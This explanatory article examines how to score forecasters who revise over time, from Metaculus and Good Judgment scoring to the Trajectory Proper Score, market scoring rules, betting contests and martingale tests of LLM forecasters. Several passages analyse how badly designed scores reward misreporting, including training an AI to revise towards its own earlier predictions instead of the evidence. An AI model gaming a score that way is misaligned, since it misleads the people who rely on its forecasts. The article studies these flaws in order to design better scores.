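Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster first predicts on day 2, revises on day 3, does nothing on day 4 and revises again on day 5.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

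Day 4 gets the same score as day 3 because the 70% forecast was still standing. Day 1 had no forecast and counts as zero, which makes the overall average lower than the average of about +33 for the four days with a forecast. An honest, well-calibrated forecaster can expect a baseline score of at least zero at any moment, so it has no reason to wait.

The **peer score** compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score and the average log score of the others. If three people give 80%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +63, +20 and −84, which add up to zero, as they do on every question. Like a skill score, the peer score corrects for difficulty, with the other forecasters as the baseline. But someone who expects to do worse than the others can gain by not forecasting, since that gives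 a score of zero.

**Coverage** is the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had a forecast standing, which is 80% in the five-day example. Until March 2024, Metaculus used coverage to help divide tournament prizes. It now adds up each forecaster's peer scores, counting zero for every question missed, and pays prizes in proportion to the square of the total. Forecasting early still helps, because someone who joins halfway through and beats the others by 20 points at every moment from then on gets only 10 points for the question.

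### The tournament that made daily scoring standard

Daily averages became well known through a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. University-based research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the official measure was the Brier score accumulated over time and across more than 200 questions, on subjects from the price of Brent crude to leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. The same article says that the winner was whoever found the fastest ways to push probabilities towards 0 or 1 without large penalties for mistakes, so the tournament rewarded speed from the start.

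The project's successor, the public site Good Judgment Open, also carries each forecast forward and averages the daily Brier scores. It leaves out the days before a person's first forecast, whereas Metaculus scores them as zero. This gives an advantage to people who join late. On the 100-day question, someone who joined for the last ten days and said 95% would have an average Brier score of 0.0025. System A, which said 95% on those days but had also forecast for the previous 90, would have 0.432. The site's leaderboards for groups of questions reduce this problem by comparing each person's score with the crowd's.

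### Vigilance and judgement

The main objection to time-averaging is that it rewards attention as well as good judgment. People differ in how often they check their forecasts, but an AI forecaster can check the news every hour on hundreds of questions at once.

Suppose an AI system and a person both start at 30% on a question that is open for 70 days and resolves yes. Important news arrives on day 21 and again on day 49. Both forecasters move to 60% after the first news and to 90% after the second. The AI system updates the same day, but the person checks only once a week and has just checked each time the news arrives, so the person updates seven days late.

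| | AI system | Person, seven days late |
|---|---|---|
| Days at 30% | 21 | 28 |
| Days at 60% | 28 | 28 |
| Days at 90% | 21 | 14 |
| Average Brier score | 0.214 | 0.262 |
| Average baseline score | +13.9 | −2.0 |

On the baseline score, the AI system looks better than chance and the person looks worse, though their judgement is identical. The delay can even hide better judgement. If the person had moved further in the right direction each time, to 70% and then 95%, their average Brier score would have been 0.233, still worse than the AI system's.

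The example exaggerates the usual penalty for delay, because the event happened and both pieces of news pointed the right way. Had the event not happened, the late forecaster would have scored better. The proof that the Brier score is proper shows that reporting p when the evidence supports q adds (p − q)² to the expected score. Each day of delay on a 30-point revision therefore adds 0.09, so 14 late days out of 70 should add 0.018 to the average score, compared with the 0.048 in the table. If news arrives at random, a person who checks weekly will be three and a half days late on average, which halves the expected penalty. Checking often therefore helps little when revisions are small, but the benefit grows quickly as revisions get larger.

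A forecast may need updating even when there is no news. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening within 100 days and is equally likely to happen on each day until it does. If it hasn't happened after 50 days, the chance that it will happen in the time left is 23%, and after 90 days it is 5%. If the event never happens, a forecaster who lowers the number every day gets an average Brier score of about 0.06, while one who posts 40% and never changes it gets 0.16. A few lines of code could make the daily adjustment. Some forecasters have proposed that platforms let people submit a curve that falls over time, so that they don't have to lower the number by hand.

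Metaculus accepts much of this objection. It writes that a user who forgets to update may score poorly from lack of time rather than poor judgement, which makes superior judgement harder to measure and reward.

### Does vigilance deserve a reward?

One reply is that vigilance is useful in itself. A reader who looks up both forecasts on a random day will find the AI system's more accurate on average, and has no reason to care whether that is due to insight or to checking the news more often. During an epidemic, a mediocre estimate from this morning can be more useful than an expert's estimate from last month.

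The reply is convincing for someone choosing between published forecasts, but weaker for someone choosing a forecaster to employ, because an employer can pay a good judge to check more often. This is even easier with AI systems, since how often a system reruns its research depends mostly on settings and cost. A developer comparing two language models would learn more by running both on the same schedule. Otherwise, the model with the larger computing budget could win just by updating more often.

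The other reply is to measure judgement separately, with a **spot score** that counts only the forecast standing at one set moment. In the example, a spot score on day 35 would give the AI system and the person the same result, because both were at 60%. On day 25 their scores would differ, because the person hadn't yet seen the news. A spot score removes the reward for vigilance only if everyone has looked at the question shortly before the chosen moment.

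Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) describes a contest run on Metaculus with the blog's readers. The contest used a snapshot of all forecasts standing on 17 January 2026 to rank contestants and divide $10,000 in prizes. Contestants could keep updating all year, but later updates would count only towards the site's general leaderboards. Everyone therefore has the same deadline and can do well without following the news until December, but the contest rankings don't measure how well contestants respond to events after the snapshot.

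Metaculus usually takes spot scores at the end of the **hidden period**, the time at the start of a question when users can't see the Community Prediction. This is a median of everyone's forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It beats most individuals, and Metaculus concedes that always copying it would earn a high total of baseline scores. The platform therefore hides it at the start of many questions, by default for two or three days and in some tournaments for weeks, so that people have to rely on their own research.

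Organisers can also give the hidden period extra weight in coverage. If they set the weight at 50%, someone who waits for the Community Prediction to appear can reach at most 50% coverage, however long the question then stays open. At 100%, only the hidden period counts. When Metaculus introduced its current scores, it also suggested ranking forecasters by the forecast they had standing when 10% of a question's lifetime had passed. This would reward early judgement and give people more time to make a first forecast, though by then they might have seen the crowd's forecast.

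### How Metaculus scores AI systems

Metaculus uses spot peer scores in its tournaments for AI forecasters, which it calls bots. For the first series, in July 2024, Metaculus announced that each question would stay open for 24 hours and that only a bot's forecast at the close would count. By spring 2026, each question stayed open for only 90 minutes, and a new one opened every two hours, day and night.

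Metaculus said it chose the short window to prevent copying. It argued that a bot could do extremely well by repeating the human crowd's forecast, without the reasoning ability it wanted to test. It hid the forecasts of bots and professionals from each other while questions were open. The short window also means that bots gain no advantage over each other from keeping their forecasts up to date, because no forecast is more than 90 minutes old when Metaculus scores it. A time-averaged score would add little over so short a period, except to penalise bots that take longer to do their research.

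Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the tournament held from 7 January to 15 April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the bots' combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast. On a yes-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where each probability is the one given to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better.

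| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 69%. In Wilson's results for the summer tournament, the professionals led by only 0.26 points. Individual professionals still looked stronger in the spring, when nine of the ten outscored every individual bot on the shared questions, according to Metaculus. The professionals also beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

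One remaining difference was that the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period. The professionals had more time to think, but a bot could use news that broke after a professional had last looked. This probably helped the bots only a little, because most of the questions settled weeks or months later.

The near-tie concerns single fresh forecasts, and a bot that is good at those may still be bad at revising them over several months. Metaculus's main bot tournaments, with $50,000 in prizes each season, don't require updating, but bots in its $7,500 Market Pulse tournament need to update their forecasts continuously while a question is open (Metaculus, 2026).

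## Scoring the whole sequence of forecasts

A time-averaged score doesn't depend on the order of the forecasts. If System A had given 95% for the first ten days, 60% for the next 30 and 20% for the last 60, its average Brier score would still have been 0.432, although its forecasts would have moved away from the truth instead of towards it. Some researchers therefore want to score the whole sequence of forecasts together.

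### Why credit for improvement fails

A simple way to reward a forecaster for moving towards the truth is to credit it with the drop in its Brier score at each revision. System A raised its forecast from 20% to 60% to 95% for an event that happened, so its Brier score fell from 0.64 to 0.16 to 0.0025. It earns 0.48 for the first revision and 0.1575 for the second, or 0.6375 in total.

That total is just the first score minus the last, 0.64 − 0.0025, because the score in the middle is subtracted once and added once:

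(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (sₙ₋₁ − sₙ) = s₁ − sₙ

This is a telescoping sum, so any error between the first forecast and the last one cancels out. If A had said 5% instead of 60% for those 30 days, it would have lost 0.2625 at one revision and gained 0.90 at the next, and its total would still be 0.6375.

The scheme also rewards a bad start. If A had opened at 1%, its total would have been 0.978. System B, which had the better daily average, gets only 0.16 because its opening forecast of 50% left less room to improve. A forecaster that understands the rule will open with a forecast it knows to be wrong. If it believes the chance is 20%, opening at 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while opening at 100% has an expected score of 0.80, which leaves far more room to improve.

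Scoring the opening forecast by its improvement over a fixed 50% forecast removes this incentive. But the intermediate scores then cancel, leaving a total of 0.25 minus the last score, so only the last forecast affects the total.

### Improving on someone else's forecast

The same differences also work well when forecasters revise one another's numbers. The economist Robin Hanson built a betting system on this idea, the market scoring rule, described in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003). The market displays one probability, which anyone can replace. At settlement, they receive the Brier score of the old number minus that of the new one, so a better number earns money and a worse one loses it. Suppose three people take A's three positions in turn, in a market that opens at 50%.

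| Report | Brier score of the number replaced | Brier score of the new number | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann says 20% | 0.25 | 0.64 | −0.39 |
| Ben says 60% | 0.64 | 0.16 | +0.48 |
| Cara says 95% | 0.16 | 0.0025 | +0.1575 |

The intermediate scores still cancel, so the payments add up to 0.2475, but this is now only the total the sponsor pays. Ann pays for her own error and can't recover the money from Ben's correction. Nobody can change the forecast before theirs, so each person does best by reporting what they believe, as under any proper scoring rule.

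Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last reports. Under the log score, a sponsor who opens a yes-no question at 50% and pays $100 per unit of score can't lose more than about $69, however many reports come in. This makes the rule attractive for scoring AI systems that update every hour.

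It is less useful for grading one system's sequence of forecasts. Ann loses 0.39 whether her 20% forecast stands for an hour or 60 days. If one system makes every report, only the last one affects its score.

The incentive to be honest is also weaker when forecasters can forecast again. Ann could post a false number, wait for Ben to follow it, and then gain points by correcting him. This works better than honesty only if Ben ends up further from the truth than her false number, so it works best against forecasters who overreact to others.

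### The Trajectory Proper Score

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score a single forecaster's path directly. They study AI agents that carry out a task in many steps and state at each step the probability that they will eventually succeed. This is a forecast path, with one outcome at the end. Their Trajectory Proper Score is a weighted sum of ordinary proper scores:

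Path score = w₁S(F₁, y) + w₂S(F₂, y) + … + w_T S(F_T, y)

Here F is the forecast at each step, y is the outcome, S is any strictly proper score and the weights w add up to 1. By default, the weights fall steadily, so early forecasts count most. With three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Using the Brier score, if A's three forecasts are the steps, A's path score is 0.374 and B's is 0.223.

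The score is strictly proper for the whole path, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by being honest at every step. The proof takes a few lines with the Brier score. Let q be the probability that the evidence supports at a given step. As with any single forecast, the expected score at that step is (F − q)² + q(1 − q). Adding up the steps gives

Expected path score = expected value of [Σ w(F − q)² + Σ w q(1 − q)]

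The forecaster can't change the second sum. The first sum is never negative, and it is zero only if F equals q at every step. The proof holds even if the steps aren't independent, which matters because every forecast in a path concerns the same event.

Every weight must be positive. If a step has a weight of zero, the forecaster can report anything at that step without affecting its score.

The grader must also fix the weights in advance and independently of the forecasts. If a grader weights each forecast by its distance from 50% so that confident forecasts count more, a forecaster that always says 50% gets a weight of zero every time and a perfect total of zero. The default weights of Raghu and colleagues depend on how many steps a task took, which nobody knows until it ends, so the grader can't set them in advance. The same problem arises for questions that can end early.

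The theorem also applies to forecasters other than AI agents. The daily averages that forecasting platforms use are Trajectory Proper Scores with equal weights. The main new contributions are the freedom to choose other weights, the treatment of unfinished paths, and a proof that some popular shortcuts fail.

### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

Developers often reduce an agent's sequence of forecasts to one probability, such as the last, the lowest or the average, and score that. Raghu and colleagues use a two-step example to show what goes wrong. The evidence first supports 50%, then either 70% or 30% with equal chance. The table shows expected Brier scores.

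| Probability that is scored | Honest forecaster | Best strategy | Score of best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.21 | Say anything first, then be honest | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.22 | Say 50%, then exaggerate to 90% or 10% | 0.21 |
| Lowest | 0.23 | Say 100%, then be honest | 0.21 |

Scoring only the last probability doesn't penalize honesty, but it ignores the first forecast. The other two methods reward misreporting. For example, if the average probability is scored, an honest forecaster that moves from 50% to 70% is scored on 60%, even though it now believes 70%. It can expect a better score by reporting 90% instead, which brings the average up to 70%. Averaging the scores of the two forecasts, as a time-averaged score does, doesn't create this incentive.

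### What the experiments found

Raghu and colleagues tested their score on Google's Gemma 4 31B model. On Tau2-Bench, which tests agents in simulated conversations with users, the model stated its confidence at each step of 201 tasks. Most of these confidence levels were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. The researchers then recalibrated them using a curve fitted on separate tasks.

Recalibration barely changed a common ranking measure, the chance that a successful task gets a higher confidence than a failed one. This fell by 0.010, about a third of its standard error. The path score, which is based on the log score, improved by 5.67, or 43 standard errors. The model scored 5.66 worse than a constant forecast of the average success rate before recalibration and 0.008 better afterwards. So the raw confidences were badly overstated, and the corrected ones contained almost no information about which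 tasks would succeed.

The size of the change is largely due to the log score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of exactly 100% on a failed task. The researchers must have capped such forecasts somewhere, and the size of the change depends on where. The experiment shows convincingly that a proper score detects overconfidence that a ranking misses. But any proper score applied to the last forecast alone might have detected it too, so this is not evidence that scoring the whole sequence is a better way to judge forecasters.

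### Paths cut off before the outcome

Some agents run out of steps before they succeed or fail. The exact version of the Trajectory Proper Score replaces the missing outcome with the probability of success at the cut-off. Suppose an agent forecasts 60% and then 40%, and has a 30% chance of success when it is stopped. The grader scores the 60% as 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30, and the 40% as 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.22. The score stays proper because, at any earlier step, the best forecast of the outcome is also the best forecast of the probability at the cut-off.

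The method works only if the reason for stopping gives no further information about the agent's chances, as with a fixed limit on steps. It doesn't work if a monitor stops agents that seem to be failing. The grader also has to know the probability at the cut-off. For an AI agent in a test environment, researchers can estimate this by rerunning the rest of the task many times and counting the successes, but they can't do the same for an election.

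When the probability is unknown, Raghu and colleagues set it to zero, which treats the unfinished task as a failure. The forecaster then scores best by reporting its chance of succeeding before the cut-off, which can be well below its chance of eventual success.

They applied this version to WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of 500 attempts, they dropped 192 that ended because the agent produced malformed output. Of the other 308, 163 finished and 145 hit the step limit. The unfinished attempts lasted 30 steps, compared with an average of 9.9 for the finished ones, but the agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups.

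Adding the unfinished attempts, which the researchers counted as failures, raised the average log score from −0.816 to −0.657. The score rose because the agent's recalibrated confidences were fairly low, not because its forecasts had improved. Another confidence measure, which averaged above 50%, scored 2.07 lower with the same attempts added. The zero rule therefore favours pessimistic forecasters, and a grader who uses it should tell forecasters that the question is about success before the cut-off.

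### Does it matter who got there first?

With equal weights, the Trajectory Proper Score ignores order too. Beuoy thinks order should matter. In his example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team an 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% chance of winning, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, so both have an average Brier score of 0.145. But each time Bob changes his forecast, he moves to the number Alice gave a quarter earlier.

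Beuoy makes them bet against each other. Both start with $50 and size their bets by the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of a bettor's wealth. At each quarter they bet at the one price where Bob wants to stake as much as Alice wants to accept. If they have made no earlier bets, this price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth.

| Start of quarter | Bob | Alice | Price | Value of Bob's holdings | Value of Alice's holdings |
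|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 | $59.45 |

In the first quarter, Bob stakes $21.43 on the home team. He will have $61.54 if it wins and $28.57 if it loses. When both forecasters then say 50%, his position is worth the average, $45.05. In the third quarter he bets against the home team at 66%, just before he raises his own forecast to 80%. He loses on both bets because he bought at 65% and sold at 50%, then sold at 66% and bought back at 80%.

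By the fourth quarter the two agree, so their bets cancel out and Bob has lost $9.45 whoever wins the game. This is odd for a measure of accuracy, because Alice gains when Bob later adopts her view, whether or not it was right. If two AI systems rely on the same misleading news report, the one that reads it first will win money from the other even if both turn out to be wrong.

### How often the contest finds the better model

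Beuoy tested the contest on a simulated game like volleyball, in which a team needs at least 100 points and a two-point lead to win. One model used the true chance of winning each point, and the other used an estimate with some error. He simulated 10,000 games of each kind and counted how often each method gave the correct model the better score.

| Error in the wrong model | Betting contest | Average log score | Average Brier score |
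|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 53% when team A's true chance per point is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Uses 50% when team A's true chance per point is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The first two rows arise because a model that gives team A 53% per point always gives it a better chance of winning the game than a model that uses 50%. The 53% model therefore has the better average score whenever A wins and the worse one whenever A loses, so which model scores better over one game depends only on who won. The contest also uses how the forecasts move during the game, which helps when the teams are equal and hurts when the winner alone is good evidence.

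The contest does best against models that change their forecasts too much, since each needless revision is a losing trade. It also becomes more accurate over repeated games. Beuoy ran 110 pairings of models with different chances per point, carrying each model's money over from game to game. After one game, the contest was the most accurate method in 50 pairings, and an average score was the most accurate in 46. After five games, those counts were 98 and 11.

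In all these tests, one of the two models was exactly right, which never happens with real forecasters. Beuoy also ran the contest between his own model and one from the website FiveThirtyEight, using the 84 games of the 2023 NBA playoffs. FiveThirtyEight's share of the money rose from 50% to about 64% over more than 31,000 plays. But one play, which won Boston a game they were losing by a point with a second left, moved its share from 47% to 69%. FiveThirtyEight had given Boston a 19% chance, and Beuoy's model 5%. Without that play, FiveThirtyEight would probably not have finished ahead, so one play can still decide a contest over thousands of forecasts.

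One advantage is that small revisions lead to small bets, so a system that changes its forecast by a fraction of a point every hour gains no extra weight.

### Does the contest reward honest reports?

Beuoy's formulas show that a forecaster could do better by misreporting, though he doesn't address this. Suppose Alice and Bob each start a single round with $50, Alice reports 50%, and Bob believes 80%. Bob's report moves the price, so he can expect to finish with $54.95 if he reports 80% and $55.00 if he reports 83%.

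The gain is tiny, but it grows in a large contest, where no single report moves the price much. If the price there is below 80%, Bob expects a profit on every dollar he bets, so he should report 100% and bet everything. Rewarding forecasters in proportion to their final money would therefore encourage extreme forecasts.

Rewarding the logarithm of final money works better. In a large contest, Bob then does best by reporting his true probability. Against Alice alone, he does best by reporting 72%, because a smaller bet gets him a better price. So the contest is close to proper only if it has many entrants and the reward is logarithmic.

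This matters little if a researcher uses the contest to compare finished models built for other purposes, as Beuoy does, but much more if a developer trains a model to win it. A second drawback is that a system's winnings depend on who else takes part, so they can't be compared with another system's winnings in a different contest.

### Asking what the forecaster expects to learn

All these methods ask a forecaster only for the probability of the event. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2021) shows how to make the forecaster also reveal at the start what information it expects to receive, and then report truthfully as that information arrives.

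An early version of the work, *Dynamically Eliciting Unobservable Information* (Chambers and Lambert, 2014), uses an example to explain why this information is useful. On Sunday, a skier considers booking a hotel for the following Saturday. The room costs $200 now and $250 from Monday. The trip is worth $500 to her if there is snow and nothing otherwise. A forecaster says the chance of snow is 50%, so booking now has an expected gain of $50.

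Suppose the forecaster adds that by Wednesday the forecast will be either 80% or 20%, with equal chance. Now she should wait and book only if it is 80%, which has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.8 × $500 − $250) = $75. If the forecaster instead expects to learn nothing before Saturday, she should book now. Today's forecast is 50% in both cases, but the best decision differs.

A grader can find out what a forecaster expects to learn by offering it options. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Chambers and Lambert imagine two people who both give themselves a 50% chance of passing a test. Each can take $6 now, or wait until after taking the test and then bet on either passing or failing, with a correct bet paying $10. Someone who expects to learn nothing from taking the test values waiting at $5 and takes the $6, while someone who expects to know the result values waiting at $10 and waits.

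A scoring rule can combine many such choices. Take the drug from the first section, with a 60% chance of approval today. Tomorrow's inspection report will move the forecast to 72% with a probability of 75%, or to 24% with a probability of 25%. The forecaster states this whole distribution. The grader then draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.63 and 0.50, and keeps them secret until the end. The forecaster will receive one of two things:

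- 0.63 for certain
- a choice tomorrow between 0.50 for certain and a payment of 1 if the drug wins approval

The grader chooses for the forecaster, based on its reports. With the stated distribution, the choice tomorrow is worth 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.665, so the grader takes it. If the forecaster had claimed to expect no news, the choice would have seemed worth only 0.60, and the grader would have taken the 0.63 instead, lowering the forecaster's expected value by 0.035. The forecaster doesn't know which numbers will come up, so any false report could reduce its expected value.

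The incentive is weak, though. A forecaster that hides the coming inspection report loses about 0.00065 on average over all possible pairs of random numbers, which is the same as the Brier penalty for misstating a probability by two and a half percentage points. It would therefore take a great many questions to distinguish forecasters that differ only in how well they anticipate news.

Chambers and Lambert prove that two separate scores cannot ensure honest forecasts if one compares tomorrow's probability with the outcome and the other compares today's distribution with tomorrow's probability. Suppose the forecaster predicts today that its probability tomorrow will be either 72% or 24%, and tomorrow's evidence supports 70%. Reporting 72% would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.0004 and make its earlier prediction look right. Training an AI system on two separate scores would therefore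 teach it to revise towards its own predictions instead of towards the evidence.

With more than one revision, the task becomes much harder, because the forecaster must also state what it expects its own later expectations to be, at every stage. Chambers and Lambert show that the obvious extension of their rule already fails with two revisions, because some different beliefs earn the same expected payment. Their general solution draws random menus of choices, each leading to further menus. Their 2021 supplement gives a short algorithm for computing the payment, so the main obstacle is the size of the reports. If each revision could go only two ways, a forecaster with 20 revisions to come would have to describe over a million possible paths, and a system that updates hourly makes 20 revisions in less than a day.

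Forecasters can simplify, for example by assuming that their future revisions follow a bell curve. The grader's job is also much easier when the news is public. The grader can ask for the chance of a clean inspection report and the chance of approval with and without one, then score the answers with ordinary rules once the facts are known. This covers only the news that the grader thought to ask about.

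## Judging the revisions themselves

Every score described so far can be computed only after a question settles. A question about a Moon landing before 2030 may stay open for years, and an AI system that updates daily will revise its forecast hundreds of times before anyone can score it. Some researchers look for mistakes in the revisions themselves, because some patterns of revision are errors whatever the outcome.

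### Why a predictable revision is an error

A rational forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, so nobody can predict from its past forecasts whether the next one will be higher or lower on average. If someone can, the forecaster should already have made that change.

Suppose a report comes out that should move a forecast from 40% to 60%, but a cautious system goes to 45%, 50%, 55% and then 60% on successive days. Anyone who knows the system's usual pattern can predict the last three revisions from the first. The delay also worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225 on the first day, 0.01 on the second and 0.0025 on the third.

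The economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a test in 1987. He took economic forecasts that forecasters had revised several times for the same target date and checked whether one revision helped to predict the next, which it wouldn't if the forecasts were efficient. He found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction, which suggests that the forecasters absorbed news too slowly. If revisions instead tend to reverse, that suggests forecasters overreact and then correct themselves.

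Nordhaus's test needs several forecasts for each event but no outcomes, so a developer can run it on questions that are still open.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a second test in 2021, based on how much a forecaster's probabilities change. The **movement** of a revision is the square of the change, so going from 50% to 80% is a movement of 0.3² = 0.09. The **uncertainty** of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is also the minimum expected Brier score from the first section.

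Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals its expected reduction in uncertainty. Let p be today's forecast and P tomorrow's, which is not yet known. Because the expected value of P is p,

E[(P − p)²] = E[P²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[P(1 − P)]

The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is today's uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected tomorrow. In the first section's drug example, where a forecast of 60% goes to 72% or 24%, the expected movement is 0.75 × 0.12² + 0.25 × 0.36² = 0.0432. That equals the expected drop in uncertainty, from 0.24 to 0.1968.

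The equality holds at every revision, so it holds for the whole path. Uncertainty is zero at settlement, so a rational forecaster's total movement, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should average p(1 − p) for an opening forecast of p. That is 0.25 for questions opened at 50%, however many times the forecaster revises. The test is therefore demanding for AI systems that update constantly. One that starts at 50% and shifts by two percentage points every hour accumulates a movement of 0.288 in 30 days, more than the 0.25 it should average over the whole life of a question.

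Here is the calculation for a question that opens at 50% and settles as yes.

| Forecast | Movement | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 100% (settled) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 0.29 | reduced by 0.25 |

Movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.04. Each revision from p to P adds (P − p)(1 − 2p) to this excess, which is positive when the forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. The first revision adds nothing, the fall from 80% to 60% adds 0.12, and the jump from 60% to 100% subtracts 0.08. Forecasts with too much movement on average tend to become extreme and then come back, while those with too little tend to start near 50% and keep drifting outwards.

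### One path proves nothing

The 0.04 doesn't show whether this forecaster is rational, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose a perfectly rational forecaster opens at 50%, moves to 80% or 20% with equal chance, and then the question settles. In 80% of cases, the outcome it favored happens, and its total movement is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. In the other 20%, the total is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73. The average is exactly 0.25, though no single path has that movement. Over 100 independent questions, the rational forecaster's average would usually fall within 0.05 of 0.25, so the test could detect a large excess but not one of 0.02.

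A rational forecaster can also climb from 20% to 95%, as System A did, but only rarely. If its forecasts form a martingale, at most about 21% of the questions it opens at 20% can reach 95% (20 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.21). If a system made that climb on half of such questions, its opening forecasts would be too low.

### Random noise looks like overreaction

A language model often gives slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose its forecasts vary randomly around its typical forecast with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each revision then includes the random errors in both the old and new forecasts, which add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the expected movement. After 50 revisions, the noise has added 0.25, as much as a rational forecaster's entire expected movement from 50% to settlement. The same noise worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, so a developer who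 looked only at accuracy would hardly notice it.

Noise also distorts tests that use today's forecast to predict the next change. A forecast that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, so high forecasts seem to fall predictably and low ones seem to rise.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They simulated 300 research projects with an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly, and added random noise to the beliefs it stated. The standard calculation gave an excess movement of 0.024 per step, which wrongly suggested that the agent overreacted. After a correction, the excess was −0.001, indistinguishable from zero.

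A reading that is too high produces a rise and then a fall, so Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from how strongly successive changes reverse each other, and subtract it. Overreaction also produces reversals, so the correction probably removes some of that too. A developer of an AI forecaster can measure noise more directly by running the system several times on the same evidence.

Whether to subtract the noise depends on where it arises. If a researcher infers a model's beliefs from its written reasoning, part of the noise comes from the measurement and isn't an error by the model. But if a system publishes the noisy numbers as its forecasts, the noise is a defect in the system because it affects the people who use those forecasts.

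Repeated questioning can also shift a model's answers in one direction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times while it could see its earlier answers. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, without any new information, and then settled. Giving the model five independent answers of its own at the start removed most of the drift. An AI forecaster that rereads its old forecasts could drift similarly, although this experiment didn't involve future events.

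### Do language models dig in?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models favour their first opinion as they reason. They had one model read another's reasoning and assign a probability to the belief it expressed at each stage. They then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = slope × earlier belief + constant

The slope is the Martingale Score, which is zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to be revised upward relative to low ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

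They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. They ran each model with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to stick to its initial view. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions.

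The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.037 means a model starting at 80% moves about two points further up in one reasoning step than a model starting at 20%. This effect is small but can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Noise can't explain the positive slopes, because it pushes the slope below zero. When two copies of a model debated opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

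More entrenched forecasting setups were also less accurate. Among setups with step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. But this is a correlation between setups that differed in model and instructions, and the models were barely better than a coin toss at forecasting.

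A positive slope also doesn't show which forecast was wrong. If a model starts at 60% and moves to 80% after more reasoning, the reasoning may have made it overconfident, or its first forecast may have been too cautious. Only outcomes can distinguish the two, by showing whether such events happen 60% or 80% of the time. The score also leaves out the constant in the equation, so a model that raised every forecast by five points would have a slope of zero, even though its revisions would be entirely predictable.

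The main limitation of He and colleagues' work for judging revised forecasts is that they studied reasoning without new outside evidence, whereas an AI forecaster revises mostly because it has read something new.

### Do language models overreact to new data?

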